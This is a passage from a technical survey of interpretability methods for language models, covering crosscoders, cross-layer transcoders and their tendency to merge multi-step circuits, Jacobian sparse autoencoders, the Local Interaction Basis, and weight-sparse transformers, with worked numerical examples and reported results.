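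Lorsa is nonetheless used in working tools. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that builds graphs for Qwen3-1.7B from transcoder features and Lorsa heads. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the feature pairs that explain its attention.

One can also retrain the model to simplify its attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse. In the retrained model, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original accounted for 90% of the attribution behind an average graph edge. The graphs describe the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

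Freezing attention patterns is still common when the research question doesn't depend on attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, fixes the patterns on each prompt and traces only the OV circuits.

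## Features that persist across layers: crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Most of the graphs described so far use a separate dictionary for each layer. If a model keeps a concept in the residual stream for several layers, each layer's dictionary learns its own feature for it, and the graph contains chains of nearly identical features. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) lists these redundant features and the compute needed to train so many dictionaries among the obstacles to using SAEs on larger models.

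*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical circuit spanning five layers. Features 1 and 2 are present in every layer. The MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which then persists through the last layer. Separate residual stream SAEs would represent features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, giving 13 nodes when three would be enough to describe the circuit. Most of the edges would only connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

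### How long features last

How often this happens in a real model depends on what counts as the same feature. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features by when they are active. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small, with a residual stream SAE at each of its 12 layers, and computed the correlation between the activations of all roughly 6 billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95.

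By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer had no match in the neighbouring layer, and in late layers the share rose to 80%. The rest were near-copies of features in the neighbouring layer. For example, one feature for the word "panic" appeared in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from one layer to the next.

These shares depend heavily on the cutoff, and a lower one would have counted more features as persistent. An experimenter chose the cutoff by looking at pairs of features with automatically written descriptions, judging whether they meant the same thing, and moving the cutoff up or down accordingly. The descriptions were sometimes wrong. One feature labelled as being about padding and cushioning actually responds to the words "pad" and "pads".

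A feature without a match in the next layer might still be present there, in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues looked for vanished features in the next layer's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. Some may have split or merged instead. For instance, a layer 2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer 4 feature responds mainly to evidence in court. A chain of related features can therefore include real changes in meaning, which a graph should preserve.

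In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each feature in this SAE has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer. The researchers expected a feature to become active at some layer and then stay active at that token through the remaining layers.

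To test this, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 8 on the other half. The variance of its layer number is 9 over all tokens but 0 for any one token. If the feature were equally active at both layers on every token, both variances would be 9. In Pythia models, the average variance of a single feature over many tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, so features did not belong to particular layers. But the average variance for one token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance for that feature. So most features were active at or near a single layer on a given token, and that layer differed between tokens.

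This seems to conflict with the "panic" chain, but the two studies define persistence differently. Balcells and colleagues match features that are active on the same tokens, even if their directions differ. In the shared SAE, a concept counts as persistent only if it keeps roughly the same direction. If the direction changes, another feature takes over. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with learned maps that bring each layer's vectors closer to the last layer's form. Features then stayed active across somewhat more layers for individual tokens, but the overall pattern remained.

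### Cross-layer superposition

A concept can also appear in several layers because the model computes it in several layers. In July 2024, Olah and colleagues listed cross-layer superposition as one of five remaining hurdles for mechanistic interpretability. In cross-layer superposition, components in several layers represent one feature together, much as several neurons do in ordinary superposition.

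This can happen because the residual stream is a sum. After two MLPs (leaving attention aside), the stream is

$$x + \text{MLP}_1(x) + \text{MLP}_2\big(x + \text{MLP}_1(x)\big).$$

If the second MLP makes little use of the first one's output, the combined output of the two layers is close to $x + \text{MLP}_1(x) + \text{MLP}_2(x)$. The layers then act in parallel, like a single MLP with twice as many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues think this is natural in a model that has more layers than a computation has steps. If the first MLP supplies 60% of a feature and the second 40%, per-layer transcoders will show two features where the model performs one step.

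Amplification is another cause. Ameisen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in several model families, and they found the same in their own 18-layer model. Anything written early therefore becomes relatively weaker after layer normalisation unless later layers write it again. This explains why graphs built from transcoders also contain copies. A transcoder needs a new feature whenever an MLP strengthens information already in the stream, though not when the information merely stays there.

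### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues proposed to learn such features once, with a dictionary that covers several layers. They called it a crosscoder. In its basic form, it computes one set of feature activations from the activation vectors $a^l$ of all the layers and uses it to rebuild each of them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^l\, a^l + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W_d^l f + b_d^l.$$

Every feature $i$ has a separate decoder vector $d_i^l$ for each layer, so its direction can change with depth. The loss is

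$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|a^l - \hat{a}^l\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|d_i^l\|_2.$$

The second term penalizes each feature by its activation times the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths across layers. A feature with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 at four layers incurs a penalty of 4, the same as four separate SAE features would. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have used the length of the four vectors concatenated, which is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and so reduced the penalty for sharing a feature across layers. They used the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs and helps reveal features specific to particular layers.

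Crosscoders trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which shows that a lot of structure recurs between layers. But a crosscoder feature takes as much compute as 18 SAE features, because it has weights for every layer. With the same amount of training compute, the crosscoders did worse than the SAEs. At large compute budgets, they needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

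The loss counts a feature once for every layer where it has a decoder vector. When each active feature was instead counted once for the whole model, as it would be in a graph, the crosscoders needed far fewer active features for a given reconstruction error.

Most of the crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, some abruptly and others over most of the model. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but many drifted considerably even while the features stayed strong. Results from a separate crosscoder, trained on activations before and after an MLP, suggested that MLPs may cause this drift by changing the direction of many features without changing their meaning. The drift would also help explain why features in the shared SAE of Lawson and colleagues rarely stayed active across many layers.

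Decoder lengths may exaggerate how much a feature depends on several layers. The 2026 paper *fmxcoders* finds that standard crosscoder features have decoder weights spread evenly over the layers, but that only one or two layers drive the average feature's activation. Many supposedly cross-layer features may therefore detect something at one layer and predict its correlates in other layers.

The basic crosscoder is awkward for circuits because it is acausal, meaning a feature can read from a late layer and write to an early one. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This version used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder and slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs. However, it needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to reach the same loss. Lindsey and colleagues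 also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. Loss changed smoothly with the window's width, and no width gave an especially good balance of performance and compute.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from a single layer and writes to that layer and later ones, as in a weakly causal crosscoder. But it helps reconstruct MLP outputs, as in a transcoder, instead of the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues described preliminary experiments with this design in October 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues based circuit tracing on it five months later.

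Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP of layer $\ell$ reads and $y^\ell$ that MLP's output. The CLT computes

$$f^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_e^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} f^k.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The prediction for layer 4 thus combines features that read at layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, each through its own decoder. Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together, with the loss

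$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|d_i^\ell\|_2\, f_i^\ell\big),$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is the single long vector made by joining all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1. The penalty for a strongly active feature is therefore close to $\lambda$ however strong it is, so the second term roughly counts the active features.

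With attention and normalisation frozen, edges work as they do for ordinary transcoders. The weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ along the residual stream is now a sum over every layer that $i$ writes to before $j$ reads:

$$\text{edge}_{i \to j} = f_i \sum_{k=\ell_i}^{\ell_j - 1} d_i^{\,k} \cdot e_j.$$

### Four copies become one node

In a hypothetical model, the first MLP detects the token "Copenhagen" and writes 1 unit along a unit vector $u$. Each of the next three MLPs reads the amount present along $u$ and adds an equal amount. A later feature then reads along $u$.

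| Layer | MLP reads | MLP writes along $u$ | Total along $u$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the token | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With per-layer transcoders, the graph has four copies of the "Copenhagen" feature. Each copy receives an edge from every earlier one, and all four have edges to the final feature, worth 1, 1, 2 and 4. With the edge from the token, the total is 11 edges.

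A CLT can represent the chain with one feature. This feature reads the token at layer 1 with an activation of 1, and its decoder vectors for the four layers are $u$, $u$, $2u$ and $4u$. It reproduces every MLP output exactly. The graph now has two edges, and the edge from this feature to the final feature has weight $1 \times (1 + 1 + 2 + 4) = 8$.

But the simpler graph implies different causal effects. Suppose we block what the second MLP writes. In the model, the third MLP then reads 1 instead of 2 and writes 1, and the fourth reads 2 and writes 2, so the final feature receives 4 instead of 8. In the CLT, the contributions to later layers come straight from layer 1 and don't depend on layer 2, so removing the layer 2 contribution leaves $8 - 1 = 7$.

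Ameisen and colleagues found a similar case in their 18-layer model with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and less fragile, since missing one copy in a long chain can cut off everything before it. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other, and the CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also takes place in the model, the CLT misrepresents the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had warned of the same risk when they proposed the design.

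### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, each with up to 10 million features in total. With the same number of features, the CLTs had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity and better automatic interpretability scores. When the largest CLT replaced all the MLPs at once, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Per-layer transcoders matched the original model's top prediction less often.

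The clearest differences were in the graphs. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues measured the share of influence on the output that they could trace all the way back to tokens instead of to error nodes. It was 0.37 for the per-layer graph and 0.61 for the CLT graph. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to important nodes, was nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.80. Shorter paths should produce this pattern, because each extra step is another chance for an influence to end at an error node.

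These comparisons use equal numbers of features, which favours the CLT because each of its features has more weights. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a CLT needs $17 \times 18 / 2 = 153$ decoder matrices, nine times as many as a set of per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the two at equal training compute, and found the CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others. Each CLT feature took more compute to train, but the CLTs made up for this by needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. Training them still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

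The CLT's advantage was much smaller in tests of whether it responds to changes as the model does. These tests altered a feature in both the original model and the version rewritten in terms of dictionary features, then compared the effects on later layers. The directions of the effects in the two models agreed about equally well for both kinds of transcoder. Per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer after the change, but over several layers the errors of the largest ones grew slightly faster than the CLT's. The CLT's gains in readability and completeness therefore did not come with a comparable gain in faithfulness to the model's mechanism.

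### When several steps become one

Merging copies is useful if the layers really do repeat the same feature. Researchers have since shown that a CLT can also merge steps that compute different things. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

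where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, so does one of the last two. The second MLP has a single neuron, which adds these four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. Each quantity has its own direction in the residual stream, so the second step clearly depends on the result of the first.

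The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. A graph of this CLT shows the inputs producing the answer in one step, without the intermediate results. Per-layer transcoders learned the correct structure, because a transcoder for the second MLP has to read what the first one wrote.

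The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. For an input that makes the expression true, a circuit with both steps needs an active feature in each layer, while the shortcut needs only one feature with two decoder vectors. Suppose that the activations, the length of each decoder vector and $c$ are all 1. Two separate features have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ (in units of $\lambda$). One feature with two decoder vectors has a joint length of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$. The reduction is the same whether the second layer repeats the first or does something new with its result, because the penalty does not depend on how the model computes its outputs.

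One proposed remedy adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors, as in the original crosscoder loss. In this example, the penalty for the shared feature would then be $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, still much less than 1.52, because the tanh levels off. That may be why someone who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another proposal lets each feature write to only the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, and in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder experiments, a windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. But two steps in neighbouring layers, like those in the toy network, could still merge.

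A lookup table is easy to learn with 16 inputs, but it would need far more features in a language model, which has many more input combinations. Critics of the experiment also wanted to see the cross-layer transcoder fail on inputs outside the training set, such as values other than +1 and −1. They thought a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers replied that a circuit should explain how the model reached its answer, and that two mechanisms could differ even if they gave the same output for every input.

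The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they used existing dictionaries to measure how much each layer's features contributed to the top prediction on several dozen prompts. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1, but with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily over the whole model.

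Both patterns could come from collapsing multi-step circuits, but harmless merging would produce them too. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT attributes all 8 units to layer 1, although the fourth MLP writes half of them. So a concentration of features in early layers isn't enough to show that a CLT has skipped a step.

A case study of the MIT software licence gives more specific evidence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer graph had one group of late features that promoted forms of "sell" and another that promoted present-tense verbs in lists. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model couldn't have memorised. The CLT graph had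 no counterpart to these verb features. It connected the "sell" features mostly to token features in the first two layers, as if the model had only memorised the text. The per-layer graph suggests that the model also uses general grammar.

The intervention supports the per-layer account, because the verb features affect the output and are not specific to the licence. It doesn't prove it, since nobody knows the true circuit and the CLT may have missed a feature. A more decisive test would block the second layer from reading what the first one wrote. If the layers work in parallel, the result should barely change. If the second step needs the first, the computation should fail. Amplification is an intermediate case. In the Copenhagen chain, blocking one link halves the signal without changing its meaning.

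## Training for sparse connections: Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE keeps most features inactive at any one token, but it doesn't limit how many features before an MLP affect each feature after it. In practice, a feature after the MLP usually depends a little on a great many features before it. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) compares this to reading code. A programmer can reason about a Python function with five arguments, but would struggle to reason about one with 32,000, even if every argument had a clear name.

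Training each SAE separately makes this worse. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCALAR* that one layer's dictionary may omit a feature that the previous layer's dictionary contains, or split it into several narrower ones. The graph then contains connections that come from the dictionaries rather than the model. Most of the methods described so far discard weak edges after training. A few groups have instead looked for features that have few strong connections to begin with.

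### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, May 2024) was an early attempt that did not use SAEs. It assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, in which case there is no superposition to undo, and rotating and scaling the activations correctly should be enough to reveal the features.

Their method starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each earlier layer, it does the following:

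1. Find the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Drop those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. On every data point, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these directions. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of this matrix and use its right singular vectors as the new directions. Drop those that barely affect the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

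For a single data point, the singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as $J = U \Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal, so each direction in $V$ affects only one direction in $U$. But the Jacobian changes from one data point to the next, and no single pair of bases makes every Jacobian diagonal. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the stacked matrix as a reasonable guess and did not prove that it gives the sparsest connections.

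They compared their basis with principal components by removing the weakest edges and counting how many had to remain for a network to keep its performance. The first test used five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. The new basis needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five transformers, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were no more likely than principal components to represent a single frequency, which is the natural unit in the algorithm these models learn.

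Results were clearer for five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The new basis needed fewer edges at every layer of every network, and in one network about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. One direction per layer separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that principal components spread over several directions. Bushnaq and colleagues set this direction to its average value for the true category of each image, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. The improvement confirms that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles, though it is unsurprising because the network was given part of the answer.

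The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a small, noisy advantage. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but few of the others they inspected had a clear meaning. They suspect their starting assumption is wrong for language models, because a model may have more features than dimensions, in which case no rotation can give each feature its own direction.

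### A penalty on the connections

SAEs don't have this limitation, because a dictionary can hold many more features than the layer has dimensions. In February 2025, Farnik and colleagues introduced Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs), which add sparse connections to the training objective. They train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, and leave the MLP unchanged. Both are top-k SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest feature activations at each token and set the others to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty on the activations.

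Let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the feature activations of the two SAEs. The function that leads from one to the other is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k.$$

From right to left, it keeps the top $k$ input features ($\tau_k$), decodes them into an activation vector ($d_x$), runs the MLP ($f$), and encodes the result as output features ($e_y$). The Jacobian entry $J_{ij} = \partial s_{y,i} / \partial s_{x,j}$ gives the effect of a small change in input feature $j$ on output feature $i$. The loss penalises the absolute values of these entries:

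$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. When $\lambda$ is zero, this trains two independent SAEs.

The last term is feasible to compute only because just $k$ features are active on each side at any token. With about 32,000 features in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, the full Jacobians have $1{,}000 \times 32{,}000^2$ entries, or about a trillion. With $k = 32$, only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries per token need to be computed, about a million times fewer. The function $\tau_k$ makes this exact by setting the derivatives with respect to inactive features to zero. It leaves the activations unchanged, since only $k$ of them are nonzero anyway.

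Computing even these entries by ordinary backpropagation would take $k$ backward passes. Farnik and colleagues avoid them with a formula for MLPs of the kind in GPT-2, which compute $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \big(E_y W_2\big)\;\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\;\big(W_1 D_x\big).$$

Here $E_y$ holds the encoder directions of the $k$ active output features, $D_x$ holds the decoder directions of the $k$ active input features, and $z$ is the input to the neurons' activation function $\phi$. This is the same sum over neurons that made MLPs an obstacle, and the middle factor in each term depends on the prompt. A JSAE keeps that factor but is trained to find features for which most of the sums are close to zero.

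### One output, two dictionaries

A small example shows what the penalty adds. Suppose two input features have activations of 3 and 1, and an MLP has three ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 receives twice the activation of input feature 1, neuron 2 receives twice that of input feature 2, and neuron 3 receives −4, so it is off. The two active neurons write to separate dimensions, so the output is (6, 2).

One possible output dictionary has features along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another has diagonal features, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

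| Output feature | Effect of input feature 1 | Effect of input feature 2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Axis B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagonal C | 1.41 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| Diagonal D | 1.41 | −1.41 | 2.83 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the output exactly with two active features, so ordinary SAE training does not favour either one. The squared entries of the Jacobian also add up to 8 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 4 for the axis features and 5.66 for the diagonal ones. With $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are 1.00 and 1.41, so training favours the dictionary in which each output feature depends on a single input feature.

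A real dictionary has to reconstruct activations across millions of tokens, and features with fewer connections may reconstruct some of them less accurately. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparser connections.

### Results on Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Because the Jacobian entries for active features are almost never exactly zero, they counted the entries above small thresholds such as 0.01. JSAEs had far fewer of these than ordinary SAEs. When $\lambda$ rose above 1, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.5$ for Pythia-410M and $\lambda = 1$ for Pythia-70M, which made the Jacobian much sparser and the language model's loss only slightly worse. Automatic interpretability scores were about the same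 as for ordinary SAEs.

A lower count could mean that all the entries had shrunk, so the paper compares several norms of the Jacobian. Uniform shrinkage would lower all the norms at a similar rate, whereas greater sparsity should have little effect on those that depend on a few large entries. The entries had shrunk slightly overall, but most of the change was an increase in sparsity.

The penalty adds little training time. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes, about 9% longer than two ordinary SAEs would take at 33 minutes each.

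As a control, Farnik and colleagues replaced the language model's trained weights with random ones. With either kind of SAE, Jacobians were sparser in the trained model than in the random one, and the penalty also made a larger relative difference in the trained model. This is useful because earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on trained and random models. One reader objected that if training merely scaled down an MLP's output, fewer Jacobian entries would pass a fixed threshold even though the computation was no simpler. The comparison of norms tested the effect of the penalty, so it doesn't rule out this explanation for the control result.

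### How far a derivative can be trusted

Like the gradients in attribution patching, a Jacobian can miss the effect of a large change. Farnik and colleagues therefore lowered input features by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5, and measured the response of the output features. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the size of the response was almost exactly what the Jacobian predicted. They also traced how output features responded to a range of input values. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight beyond it, and 2% had some other shape. Most of the failed predictions occurred when the change turned off an output feature that was close to its threshold.

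These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate. Most entries are tiny, so many of the correct predictions must be predictions of almost no change. The test also covers only pairs of active features and changes one input at a time, so it can't detect an inactive output feature that would turn on, or two inputs that matter only in combination.

A relationship that is linear on one prompt may also have a different slope on another. In Pythia-410M, the median pair's Jacobian entry had an average size of about 0.0007, with a standard deviation across tokens of about 0.0003. The connections are therefore fairly stable, but they are not fixed like the weights between transcoder features.

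Farnik and colleagues also looked at some of the strongest connections. In one, both features were active on words like "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t", and the Jacobian entry reached 0.4. This connection is easy to read, but both features seem to have the same meaning, so it shows the MLP reinforcing a feature instead of computing a new one. They consider interpreting such pairs a subtle problem and leave it to future work.

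### JSAEs and transcoders

A transcoder's hidden layer is sparse, but its inputs and outputs remain dense vectors. A JSAE keeps the original MLP and describes its inputs, its outputs and the links between them sparsely. Farnik and colleagues argue that the two methods provide different information, since a transcoder feature shows that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a JSAE shows which few input features produced a given output feature. They see no meaningful way to compare the two methods numerically at present.

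In circuit tracing, JSAEs avoid the risk that a replacement layer computes the right output differently from the original MLP. But transcoder features have fixed weights to features in other layers, so a circuit graph can span the whole model. JSAEs cover one MLP at a time, and their penalty doesn't apply to attention or to the connections between one MLP's output features and the next MLP's input features.

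The formula also assumes the older MLP design of GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the input together. Farnik and colleagues expect the formula to be easy to extend to gated MLPs, but they haven't shown that the connections would be as sparse in those models. There is some evidence that transcoders do worse on gated MLPs, and JSAEs might too.

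### An outside test

Fillingham and colleagues tested JSAEs on a four-layer, 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare. They removed connections in order of increasing importance and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, rather than counting large derivatives. Their score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Summed over all four MLPs, the score for JSAEs was 8.5% lower than for ordinary top-k SAEs. It was 24.5% and 9.6% lower in the two middle layers but 14.1% higher in the last. JSAEs did far worse in the first layer in percentage terms, though the scores there were tiny and that layer's penalty was probably badly tuned.

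This gain is modest compared with the large drop in the number of big derivatives. One reason may be that the score also counts reconstruction errors, which the penalty tends to increase. Because the model is so small, the result may also be weak evidence about larger ones.

Fillingham and colleagues could not train JSAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, so they proposed the Staircase SAE as an alternative. Each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier layers plus some new ones, so the same dictionary feature can represent something that persists across layers, much as in a crosscoder. Across transformer blocks, this improved the score per possible connection by 63% but made the total score 29% worse. The results differ because the Staircase SAEs have more possible connections. In the last block they had 20 times as many as the ordinary SAEs, so a total score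 more than twice as large, and therefore worse, still counted as an 89% improvement per possible connection. The total seems more relevant for someone who has to read the circuit.

### Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues published circuit tracing in 2025, weeks after JSAEs appeared. Their CLTs have no penalty on connections, so JSAEs developed in parallel with circuit tracing rather than leading to it. One researcher later combined the two ideas by training CLTs, along with SAEs for attention outputs, so that each feature depends on few earlier ones.

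In an ordinary CLT, every pair of features has a fixed weight, including pairs that are never active together. The modified version multiplies each weight $w_{ij}$ by a learned switch $m_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$\text{input to feature } i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, f_j.$$

A penalty during training turns most of the switches off. The connections they control are then exactly zero, so nobody has to choose a threshold when drawing the graph. The remaining connections are the same for every prompt, whereas in a JSAE each token can have its own set of strong connections.

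In experiments on Pythia-70M, with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections were interpretable. But reconstruction error was high, and a large share of the features never became active. Ordinary dictionaries trained the same way had much the same problem with inactive features, so the sparse connections were probably not its main cause. Errors also built up from layer to layer, even with every switch on. The researcher doubted that the connections were more informative than the largest weights between ordinary dictionary features, but hadn't compared them.

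Feature splitting is a more basic difficulty. A later feature may respond to animals in general while the earlier dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats. The later feature then needs hundreds of connections where a single "animal" feature would have been enough. Attention patterns also still come from the original model, as they do in circuit tracing.

### Weight-sparse transformers

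If sparse connections are hard to find in a finished model, another option is to train a model to have them from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Their circuits use the model's own neurons and channels as nodes, without a dictionary, and the nonzero weights as edges.

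The models learned to predict Python code. For 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well, freezing every other node at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quote, and another distinguishes double quotes from single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. Since the circuit includes the head's queries and keys, it also explains why the head attends to the opening quote, which a graph with frozen attention patterns can't do.

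A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and uses the result as a measure of nesting depth. In a long list the average should become too small, which suggests a weakness. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few of the circuits described earlier have led to such a specific prediction about new inputs.

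The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the approach to produce frontier models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists unstable training and poor scalability as the approach's main limitations.

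Findings about a sparse model also apply only to that model, unless it can be connected to an existing one. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training bridges, which are maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one at each layer. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

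Sparsifying an existing model raises the same question of whether its circuits survive. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compared GPT-2's attention before and after making it sparse. The important connections overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited degree. The paper treats this reorganisation as part of the method's purpose.

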